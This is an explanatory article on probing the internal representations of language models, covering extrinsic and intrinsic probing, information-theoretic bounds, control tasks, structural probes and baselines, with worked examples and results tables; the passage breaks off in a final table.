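# Intrinsic and extrinsic probing of neural language representations

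## Representations, neurons and probes

A neural language model is a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. It represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and anything it computes about grammar or meaning has to pass through these vectors. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each number stands for. Probing is a method for finding out what information the vectors carry. A researcher collects the vectors that a model computes for a set of words, then trains a second, much smaller model, the probe, to predict a known property of each word from its vector, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. If the probe predicts tense better than chance on new words, the vectors carry information about tense. Extrinsic probing tests only whether a probe can predict the property, while intrinsic probing also examines how the vector encodes it, for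 example whether the information is in a few of the numbers or spread across many.

Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same in 2016 with the internal states of a translation network. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups applied probing to vectors for whole sentences, Alain and Bengio proposed it for image models, and Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema used the term "diagnostic classifiers". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes with the pattern classifiers that neuroscientists apply to brain scans. Researchers can read every number in a language model exactly, whereas the smallest readable unit in a brain scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Barez,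 Wu and colleagues, in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural representations. In October 2026, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, in *What do your logits know?*, used linear probes on models that had to answer a yes-or-no question about a picture. They recovered details from the models' internal states that the question never mentioned, such as the colours of objects in the background.

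### From a sentence to a grid of vectors

Most of today's language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, and they build their vectors in much the same way. Take the sentence "They make bread". A tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a starting vector of *d* numbers for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to every vector. Attention adds information from other positions, so that the vector for "make" can pick up the plural subject "They". A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that treats each position separately, then adds the result of a further computation on that vector alone. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write this as

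h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is a grid after layer ℓ, with *d* rows and one column per token, and h′_ℓ is the same grid after attention has added its output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the sum, what an early layer adds can persist to the end.

A representation is the vector for one word at one layer, which is one column of the grid. In the multilingual version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, each representation has 768 numbers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that *It's How You Ask* (2026) probes layer by layer, has 28 layers with 3,072 numbers each, so a researcher could examine 86,016 numbers for a single token.

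A neuron is one coordinate of a representation, such as the twelfth number in the vector at layer 5. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020), which drew the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic probing, uses "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably. The twelfth neuron's value changes from word to word but its position in the vector is fixed, so it makes sense to ask whether the neuron tends to be high for past-tense verbs and low for present-tense ones.

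Word vectors can be static or contextual. fastText, an older method that learns vectors from words and the fragments of their spelling, gives each word form one static vector of 300 numbers, which is the same in every sentence. "Make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "They make", but fastText has the same vector for both, so no probe could use that vector to tell them apart. ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, compute contextual vectors, which differ from one sentence to the next. BERT uses the words on both sides of a word. GPT-2, Llama and most other models that generate text use only the words before it, so in "They make bread" their vector for "make" can reflect "They" but not "bread".

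### Grammatical labels

Researchers train a probe on words whose properties are already known. In this literature, these properties are mostly morphosyntactic attributes, the grammatical categories that a language marks on its words, such as number, tense, gender or case. Each attribute has a small set of possible values. The English verb "has" is third person, singular and present, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues write as {person = 3, number = SG, tense = PRS}. A probe normally predicts one attribute at a time. Given the vector for "has", a tense probe should output "present" and a number probe should output "singular".

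Two large annotation projects supply most of the labels. Universal Dependencies (UD) is an open project with more than 600 contributors, who annotate the grammar of running text word by word in collections called treebanks. The November 2017 release, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used, had 102 treebanks in 60 languages. By November 2025, UD had 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to *Download UD treebanks*. The current release, *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026), contains about 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words.

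UniMorph is a collection of inflection tables that list word forms outside any sentence, with tags such as V;PRS;3;SG for "drinks". By 2022 it covered 182 languages and 122 million inflected forms (Batsuren, Goldman and colleagues, *UniMorph 4.0*). Its tagging scheme began with 23 dimensions of meaning and more than 212 features. A table of forms cannot settle whether a given "make" is singular or plural, because that depends on the sentence. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore took their words and labels from the UD treebanks, which label words within sentences. They translated the labels into UniMorph's scheme using a fixed set of rules from *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* (McCarthy, Silfverberg and colleagues, 2018).

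The labels are imperfect. When McCarthy and colleagues checked their translated tags against UniMorph's own entries, average recall was 64.13%, partly because each resource has gaps. The choice of data also limits what the results cover. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dropped every value with fewer than 100 distinct word forms in the training, validation or test data. This removed the Spanish future tense, so their Spanish results for tense concern only the distinction between present and past. For English, only number and tense remained.

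### A probing experiment, step by step

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran the standard procedure on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and on six languages. They fed sentences from UD treebanks through each model with its weights frozen, because training could otherwise teach the model the property being tested. At every layer, they stored the target word's vector and the word's label, such as "past" or "plural". When the tokeniser split a word, they used the vector of its last piece, whereas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues average over the pieces.

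They then trained two kinds of probe at each layer. The linear probe computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the neurons and picks the label with the highest score. Its weights come from a single formula, ridge regression:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X holds the training vectors, one per row. Y holds the labels, with a 1 in the column for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the penalty on large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set too closely. The other probe is an MLP with one hidden layer of 64 units. It computes softmax(ReLU(hW₁)W₂) for a vector h, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The MLP can separate labels along a curved boundary, which a linear probe cannot. For a 768-number vector and two labels, the linear probe has 1,536 weights and the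 MLP has 49,280, so the MLP can more easily learn the task from the training labels alone.

The last step is to test the probe on vectors held out from training. On English inflection, Li and Subramani's linear probes were 90 to 100% accurate at nearly every layer of every model family, and the MLPs followed the same pattern. Accuracy was slightly lower for Turkish, at roughly 80 to 90%. Errors were concentrated in rare categories, such as comparatives, superlatives and uncommon verb forms. Accuracy in identifying a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") varied more across layers. In English, linear accuracy started between 80 and 100% and fell with depth, and in Turkish it dropped from 95% to 25%. However, a control for memorised words suggests that much of the accuracy in the early layers came from surface correlations.

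In Belinkov's general description of probing, a model *f* computes a representation f_l(x) of an input *x* at layer *l*, and a probe *g* maps that representation to a property *z*. The resulting score depends on *f*, on *g*, and on the words used to train and test *g*. Belinkov gives the example of an experiment that yields 87.8 and asks whether that score is high or low.

A probe's accuracy is usually compared with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of ignoring the vector and always guessing the most common label. This baseline varies widely between tasks. The English test data of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues contains 940 present-tense and 981 past-tense words, so always answering "past" is right 51% of the time. It also contains 7,266 singular and 1,364 plural words, so always answering "singular" is right 84% of the time. An accuracy of 87.8% would therefore be strong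 evidence about tense but rather weak evidence about number.

### Measuring information in bits

Information theory offers a scale on which blind guessing scores zero. The entropy of a label T measures how uncertain it is before anyone has looked at the vector:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible values t, and p(t) is how often each occurs. If half of all verbs are past and half present, H(T) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For the English number data above, which split 84 to 16, H(T) is only 0.63 bits, because guessing "singular" every time would be right 84% of the time.

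Mutual information (MI) is the part of this uncertainty that the representation R removes:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T|R) is the average uncertainty about the tense that remains once R is known. The MI is the full 1 bit if the vector always determines the tense, because no uncertainty remains, and 0 if the vector is irrelevant to tense.

Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly for real representations. That would require the true probability of each label given every possible vector, and a few thousand example words cover almost nothing of a 768-dimensional space. A probe supplies a substitute. For each held-out word it outputs a probability q for the correct label, and the average of −log₂ q over those words is its cross-entropy. This quantity can be split into two parts:

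cross-entropy = H(T|R) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities q lie from the true ones p. It is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as H(T|R), and putting it in the place of H(T|R) can only make the MI look smaller:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

So a probe gives a lower bound on the information in the vectors. The bound holds only up to sampling error, because both terms on the right are estimates from a finite set of words. Those words must be held out from training, because a large probe could memorise every label in its training set and drive the cross-entropy there to zero, whatever the vectors contained.

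Suppose two tenses are equally common, and a probe is right on nine words in ten and always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9. Its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits, so the vectors hold at least 0.53 bits about tense. Now suppose another probe makes the same choices but always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99. Each mistake now has a loss of 6.6 bits, the cross-entropy rises to 0.68, and the bound falls to 0.32. At a confidence of 0.9999, the bound drops below zero and is useless, because true MI is never negative. Only the probe's confidence differs between the three cases, so a low bound may just reflect a poor probe, although a high bound is good evidence that the information is there.

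To compare attributes with different entropies, researchers divide MI by H(T). The result, normalised MI (NMI), runs from 0 to 1.

### Why accuracy can mislead

If 84% of words are singular, a probe for English number can be 84% accurate by ignoring the vector and giving every word an 84% chance of being singular. Its cross-entropy is 0.63 bits, the same as the entropy of the label, so its bound on MI is zero. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, met a similar problem when they probed for whether a sentence is grammatical, because some of their test sets had unequal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They reported the area under the ROC curve instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Blind guessing gives an area of 0.5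 regardless of the proportion of grammatical sentences.

Latin shows how far off a raw percentage can be. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues probed Latin words for seven attributes, in both fastText and BERT, and averaged slightly over 65% accuracy. The test counts they list give the score for always naming the most common value:

| Latin attribute | Most common value | Share of test words |
|---|---|---|
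| Mood | indicative | 84.1% |
| Person | third | 79.2% |
| Aspect | perfective | 76.8% |
| Number | singular | 73.5% |
| Tense | present | 53.9% |
| Gender | masculine | 50.1% |
| Case | accusative | 37.4% |
| **Average** | | **65.0%** |

The probe had done about as well as guessing without the vectors, and NMI was roughly zero. For this reason, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues prioritized mutual information over accuracy in their analysis. But the near-zero figure is only a lower bound, and BERT's Latin vectors may well contain grammatical information that this probe failed to find. The probe assumes that the vectors for each value follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which the researchers concede is unlikely to be true. For Latin case, it also had just 3,845 training words to learn five values in up to 768 dimensions.

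## What separates extrinsic from intrinsic probing

Intrinsic probing goes beyond extrinsic probing by examining how a representation encodes a property. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues take this to mean, in particular, finding which neurons correlate with the property.

Let s(C) be the score of a probe given only a subset C of the neurons, and let D be the full set. Extrinsic probing measures s(D), while intrinsic probing compares s(C) across many subsets, including D.

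Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call the goals of intrinsic probing a "proper superset" of those of extrinsic probing, meaning that they include all the extrinsic goals and at least one more. An intrinsic study therefore fails whenever its extrinsic part fails. For example, their probe found almost no information in the Latin vectors, so it could not show how those vectors arrange Latin grammar. The superset relation applies only to goals, because an intrinsic study needs a probe that can score many subsets of dimensions with little computation, and such a probe may predict worse than the best one available. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested a different probe on 29 combinations of language and attribute. It generally found more information than the earlier Gaussian probe.

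### Two representations with the same accuracy

In a made-up example, past and present tense are equally common and are labelled +1 and −1. Two models each represent a verb by three coordinates, each also +1 or −1. In representation A, the first coordinate matches the label for 89.6% of verbs and the other two are coin flips. In representation B, each coordinate matches the label for 80% of verbs, and the errors are independent across coordinates.

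The best probe for A copies the first coordinate and is right 89.6% of the time. The best probe for B takes a majority vote. All three coordinates match the label with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two match with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The vote is therefore also right 89.6% of the time. The two representations differ only when the probe sees fewer coordinates:

| Coordinates available | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | MI, A | MI, B |
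|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 89.6% | 80% | 0.52 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Best two | 89.6% | 80% | 0.52 bits | 0.46 bits |
| All three | 89.6% | 89.6% | 0.52 bits | 0.59 bits |

An extrinsic study that reports accuracy gives only the bottom row, where A and B look the same. An intrinsic study also gives the other rows, which show that A is focal, with all the information in one coordinate, and that B is dispersed.

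Adding a second coordinate from B does not improve the probe's accuracy, because its predictions are no better than chance when the two disagree. It does add 0.18 bits, because the two coordinates agree for 68% of verbs and are then right 94% of the time, so the probe can assign those predictions higher confidence. B holds more bits than A in total for the same reason. Predictions from B are right 98% of the time when all its coordinates agree and 80% when they don't, whereas every prediction from A is equally uncertain. Like accuracy, however, a total in bits does not show how the information is spread across coordinates. A single coordinate that matched the label just under 92% of the time would also hold 0.59 bits.

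Li and Subramani found something similar in real models. They measured how many directions account for most of the variation among a layer's vectors. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few directions accounted for 90 or even 95% of it, while in Llama and OLMo-2 the compression was more gradual. Probe accuracy for inflection stayed high throughout, which shows that steady accuracy can hide a large change in the vectors' geometry. The compression does not reveal where inflection is encoded, because it coincides with a few neurons taking very large values, up to about 8,000 in one Qwen model.

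Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wanted to know how information is arranged across neurons partly because people can inspect a few neurons by hand. When they plotted English verbs on the two BERT neurons most informative about tense, the past and present forms fell into largely separate clouds. They also wanted to test finer hypotheses, and drew on neuroscientists' distinction between focal and distributed processes in the brain, citing a 2018 study by Bouton and colleagues that applied it to the perception of speech sounds. By analogy, a researcher could predict that one model encodes gender focally, in a few neurons, while another spreads it across many. Accuracy on the whole vector cannot test this prediction. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, were interested in practical uses, such as removing unimportant neurons or controlling whether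 a translation system picks the German "Sie" or "du". Those uses require finding neurons that the model relies on, and a correlation with a label is not enough to identify them.

### Four claims about a property

Studies of a model's internals make claims of roughly four strengths:

| Claim | Example for tense in BERT | Evidence that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | Some probe predicts tense from the vectors | Extrinsic probing |
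| Easily extractable | A linear probe predicts it from a few examples | Extrinsic probing with a limited probe or limited data |
| Arranged in a stated way | Two neurons largely separate past from present | Intrinsic probing |
| Used by the model | Changing those neurons changes the verb forms BERT predicts | Intervention |

Even the claim that a property is extractable depends on the probe. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019), his introduction to the structural probe, John Hewitt notes that probing only tests whether a model encodes a property "in a manner extractable by my probe".

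*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates ease of extraction with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw byte values. The printout contains more information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Extrinsic probing can take ease of extraction into account, for instance by allowing only linear probes, but it still treats the vector as a whole.

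A property can have a simple arrangement and still be hard to extract, so the table is not a strict ordering. Suppose two coordinates are coin flips, and a verb is past when they are equal and present when they differ. Either coordinate alone gives 0 bits of information about tense, and together they give the full 1 bit. This describes the arrangement completely, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right.

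Neither kind of probing shows that a model uses the information a probe finds. A neuron can correlate with tense even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) say of their own results in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

### Layers, weights and reversed probes

Extrinsic and intrinsic probing differ in their goals, so the same probe can be used for either. Alain and Bengio trained a linear probe at each stage of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the image's category. The error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block of layers. These probes were extrinsic because each tested whether the category could be predicted linearly from one whole representation.

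Tenney and colleagues compared layers more directly. They probed the 24-layer version of BERT on eight tasks, ranging from parts of speech to coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). In one analysis, the probe learned how much weight to give each layer. In another, they added layers one at a time and recorded how much the score rose. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated in a few layers, while those for some semantic tasks were spread almost evenly across all layers.

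Comparing layers is intrinsic probing if the object of study is the whole stack of layers. The vectors for one word, laid end to end, form one long vector in which each layer is a block of coordinates, and Tenney and colleagues asked which blocks matter. Stańczak and colleagues likewise say that their approach extends from neurons to layers. But Tenney and colleagues' results don't show how information is arranged within a layer, and which layers seem to matter depends on the measure. Most of the improvement in score came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the learned weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, a 2020 comparison of a Dutch model with multilingual BERT, also found that information about parts of speech was more spread across layers than the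 peak in performance suggested.

A linear probe becomes an intrinsic tool when a researcher reads its weights. Dalvi and colleagues trained linear probes on translation and language models, then ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. In the imaginary example, the ideal weights for a logistic probe are 2.15, 0 and 0 for A, and 1.39 for each coordinate of B, so the weights show how the information is arranged. But weights can mislead because they also depend on a coordinate's scale. If A's first coordinate took the values +10 and −10, its ideal weight would fall to 0.215 even though it carried the same information. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues warn that weights are also sensitive to a neuron's variance, to correlations between neurons and to the penalty used in training, and they prefer to select neurons by how well a probe predicts from them.

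Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of prediction because scores for different properties are hard to compare. Ordinary probes of wav2vec2, a speech model, identified the speaker from its vectors with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this does not mean that the speaker shapes the vectors more than the speech sound does. The paper's "encoding probe" predicts the vector from a list of known features. The researchers remove one feature and measure how much more of the vector's variance goes unexplained. In text and speech models, they found that syntax and word identity each made a contribution that the other could not replace.

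An encoding probe would distinguish A from B. The label explains 21% of the total variance in A and 36% in B. In A, it explains 63% of the variance in one coordinate and none in the other two, while in B it explains 36% in every coordinate. The totals show how much the label shapes each representation, and the per-coordinate figures show where. Shen and colleagues stress that the method is still observational, so it cannot show what the model does with a feature.

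### The structural probe

The structural probe in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tests whether the geometry of word vectors matches a sentence's parse tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. This arrangement involves no particular neurons. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" and "was" are neighbours in the text but four links apart in the tree. "Chef" and "was" are one link apart, because it is the chef who was out of food.

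The probe is a matrix B that maps each vector h to a new vector Bh. The squared distance between two words after the mapping is

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j))

Training adjusts B to minimise the average absolute difference, over all pairs of words in each sentence, between these squared distances and the number of links between the words. The same B is used for every sentence. A second probe of the same form is trained to make the squared length of Bh match a word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root of the tree.

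Squared distances suit trees well. Suppose each link has its own unit direction, at right angles to all the others, and each word's vector is the sum of the directions on the path from the root. The difference between two words' vectors then includes the direction of each link between them once, so its squared length equals the number of links. "Store" and "was" are four links apart, so their squared distance is 4 and their ordinary distance is 2.

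Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on newspaper sentences with hand-made parse trees. To recover a tree for a new sentence, they joined the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance, then counted how many links were correct:

| Representation | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's input layer, without context | 26.8% |
| Each word linked to the next, with no vectors | 48.9% |
| ELMo's input layer passed through an untrained network | 59.8% |
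| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network mixes in context without having learned anything about language, so the gap between 59.8% and 82.5% is better evidence than the 82.5% alone. Hewitt and Manning claim that one fixed way of measuring distance in the vector space approximately reproduces the trees. Because this claim is about how the vectors encode syntax, the structural probe is intrinsic in the broad sense.

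The structural probe does not meet the narrower goal of finding informative neurons. Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions in Bh and found no further gain in accuracy beyond 64 or 128, compared with 768 or 1,024 in the original vectors. But each new dimension can be a weighted sum of all the original neurons, so syntax could occupy a small subspace and still be dispersed across neurons. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry* (2021) reports that a range of linguistic features in ELMo and BERT lie in low-dimensional subspaces that mostly do not line up with individual neurons.

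Later work supports the proposed geometry only as an approximation. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) found BERT's syntax more accessible after a particular non-linear transformation, so the linear map is not the best description. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes tended to link nearby words. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall, the probes recovered links far more accurately than distances between the raw vectors did, but only about as accurately for links ten levels deep in a tree. In August 2026, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* confirmed the effect of distance and found that the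 probe also does worse on grammatical relations whose head words are more varied.

The evidence is mixed on whether the probe responds to syntax alone. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a word's predictability had little effect on accuracy, which suggests the probe does not depend on familiar word combinations. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested syntactic probes on grammatical sentences that made no sense. The probes consistently did worse than on ordinary text, one of them by an average of 15.4 percentage points, so clues from meaning probably account for part of their scores on ordinary text.

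### Other meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Researchers also apply these words to the evaluation of word vectors. Şahin, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *LINSPECTOR*, describe intrinsic evaluation as testing vectors directly on benchmarks, which might check whether similar words have similar vectors or whether the vectors reflect that "man" is to "woman" as "king" is to "queen". Extrinsic evaluation uses the vectors in an application, such as machine translation. LINSPECTOR is a set of probing tasks for 24 languages, and Şahin and colleagues call some of their experiments with it intrinsic. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues classify it as extrinsic probing, because it tests only whether properties are predictable.

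Research on social bias uses the two terms in their evaluation sense. An intrinsic metric measures bias in the vectors, for example by testing whether "nurse" lies closer to female names than to male ones. An extrinsic metric measures bias in an application's results, for example by checking whether a hiring tool ranks equally qualified men and women differently.

The "intrinsic dimension" of a set of vectors is the number of independent ways in which they vary, allowing for curved surfaces. For example, points on a crumpled sheet of paper have intrinsic dimension 2, although the sheet sits in three-dimensional space. The measure is geometric and involves no labels. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, measured it in six language models and found that it was higher for sentences with clauses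 nested by "that" than for matched sentences with clauses joined by "and". Intrinsic dimension describes how complex the vectors are as a set, whereas dimension selection is a search for the neurons that best predict a chosen property.

Dalvi and colleagues use the words in yet another way, even though they study individual neurons. They call their ranking of neurons by probe weights "extrinsic" because it relies on labels from outside the model. Their "more intrinsic" method uses no labels. They train several models on the same task and rank a neuron highly if its activity closely tracks that of some neuron in another model. Stańczak and colleagues count the label-based ranking as intrinsic probing because it identifies where in the vector a property is encoded.

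## Whether the probe reads the representation or learns the task

A probe's accuracy in predicting a property does not prove that the vector encodes that property, although researchers commonly infer this because the vector is the probe's only input. The probe also learns from thousands of labelled examples, and some of its accuracy comes from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a vector that preserves its input. In the extreme case, the vector could be an arbitrary serial number for the word, and the probe could learn which label goes with each number. It would be accurate even though the vector held no information about grammar.

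A word's identity alone predicts its part of speech quite accurately. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave every word in a newspaper test set the tag it had most often in the training set. This was right 89.9% of the time, with about 45 tags to choose from. A probe with 97% accuracy therefore beats this baseline by only about 7 points, and it could gain some of those by memorising which words occur together.

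### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can memorise by training it on a second task that has no grammar in it. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary (a word type), draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, as in the real data.
2. Relabel the text so that every occurrence of the word has the tag it drew. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective in both "a long run" and "they run".
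3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors with these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Because the draws are independent, the label of "run" doesn't help predict the label of "walk", so the probe has to learn each word's label separately. The task is still solvable, because a word has the same label in the test data as in training. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus correct guesses on the rest. If 95% of test words had occurred in training and a guess was right one time in ten, the maximum would be 95.5%.

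Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 training sentences:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same MLP with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP score almost the same on real tags. But the MLP also learned 92.8% of the arbitrary labels, so its high score on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. The linear probe's 97.2% on real tags is better evidence, although even a weighted sum of neurons could memorise a good deal.

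Dropout, which sets random parts of a network's input or hidden layer to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It did not help here, probably because it mainly discourages a network from learning patterns that fail on new data, and memorised word labels still work on test sentences that contain the same words. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and reduced accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also raised selectivity for parts of speech.

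Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on. For the control version, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The large MLP scored 92.3% on real dependencies and 93.0% on the random rules, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, reached 89.0% and 82.4%. The MLPs tuned for selectivity were still the most accurate on real dependencies or close to it, so using only the simplest probes could miss some syntactic information.

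### A reversed ranking of layers

Several studies had found that part-of-speech probes did better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Selectivity gives the opposite order. The table shows Hewitt and Liang's results for the linear probe, with the middle column worked out from the other two:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network over ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
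| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Nearly all the variation is in the random-tag column. Layer 1 is closer to the input, so a probe can identify the word more easily from it, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that this explains layer 1's slightly higher accuracy on real tags. A probe on layer 2 is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network, but it gets much less help from word identity and must be relying on something ELMo learned.

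This does not prove that layer 2 contains more information about parts of speech, because a layer can become more selective just by making words harder to identify, as long as accuracy on the real task stays high. The reversal is also not general, since the simpler dependency probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2).

### Other baselines

Control tasks keep the vectors and change the labels. Other baselines change the vectors or the test words, and each addresses a different explanation of a high score:

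| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Most common label for each word | The probe only looks words up |
| Vectors without context | The word's own vector is enough, and its context adds nothing |
| Randomly initialised model | The input and the architecture are enough, and training adds nothing |
| Test words absent from training | The probe has memorised a label for each word |

Zhang and Bowman used the first three. They used a large MLP to probe LSTMs, which are networks that read a sentence word by word. Vectors without context gave about 90% accuracy, no better than looking words up. An untrained LSTM with random weights throughout reached 93.8%, compared with 97.0% for the best trained one.

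The gap between the trained and untrained networks widened when Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on 1% of the data, roughly 400 sentences. Accuracy on the first layer fell to 74.5% for the untrained network but only to 94.8% for the best trained one. They suspected that the probe on the untrained network had memorised combinations of neighbouring words, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a vector, and the untrained networks did better than every trained one. Training the networks had made it easier to predict the words' grammar from the vectors, but harder to identify the exact words.

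An untrained model can also supply a significance test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis found responses to social scenes in the brain scan of a dead fish. The paper compares BERT with 100 copies whose weights are random. If *b* of the copies match or beat the trained model's accuracy, then

p = (1 + b) / 101

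so at the usual 5% level, no more than four copies may do as well as the real BERT. Every BERT layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than chance, but none was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers do not necessarily lack the information. Much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the test measures what training added to a layer.

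An untrained model scores higher the more the words alone determine the answer. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports that untrained versions of two multilingual models beat the majority baseline but did far worse than the trained versions, and that they relied mostly on word identity. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes had to separate true statements from false ones, which depends on how the words combine. Probes on the trained Llama-3.1-8B achieved a perfect area under the ROC curve of 1.0. With random weights, the area was between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.50 is chance.

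Testing a probe on words absent from its training set is the most direct guard against memorisation. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) cites an experiment in which a probe accurately predicted a meaningless random feature because the same words occurred in training and testing. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) separates words more strictly, by their base form. If the training set contains the pair "body" and "leg", neither "bodies" nor "legs" may occur in the test set. This reduces the amount of data, because the researchers must discard every pair that has one word in each set.

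With such a split, a control task has little left to measure. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for the letters in words, omits it for this reason. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), which probes for word frequencies, did run controls on unseen words and word sequences. The control probes did worse than always guessing the average, so their scores were negative, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

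Belinkov's review describes a related control in bits. A control function *c* removes something from the representation *h*, such as the context, and the gain for a property *z* is the information lost:

G = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

The gain cannot be negative, because processing a vector cannot add information to it. Pimentel and colleagues proposed the gain as an improvement on control tasks, but Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two criteria almost equivalent.

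### Random labels can be easy to read from the vectors

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that this is not quite right. They did without a separate probe. Instead they gave GPT-2 a sentence and the word in question, and trained 200 artificial tokens placed in front of the text so that GPT-2's own next prediction would be the correct tag. GPT-2's weights stayed fixed. They compared this method with ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights:

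| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
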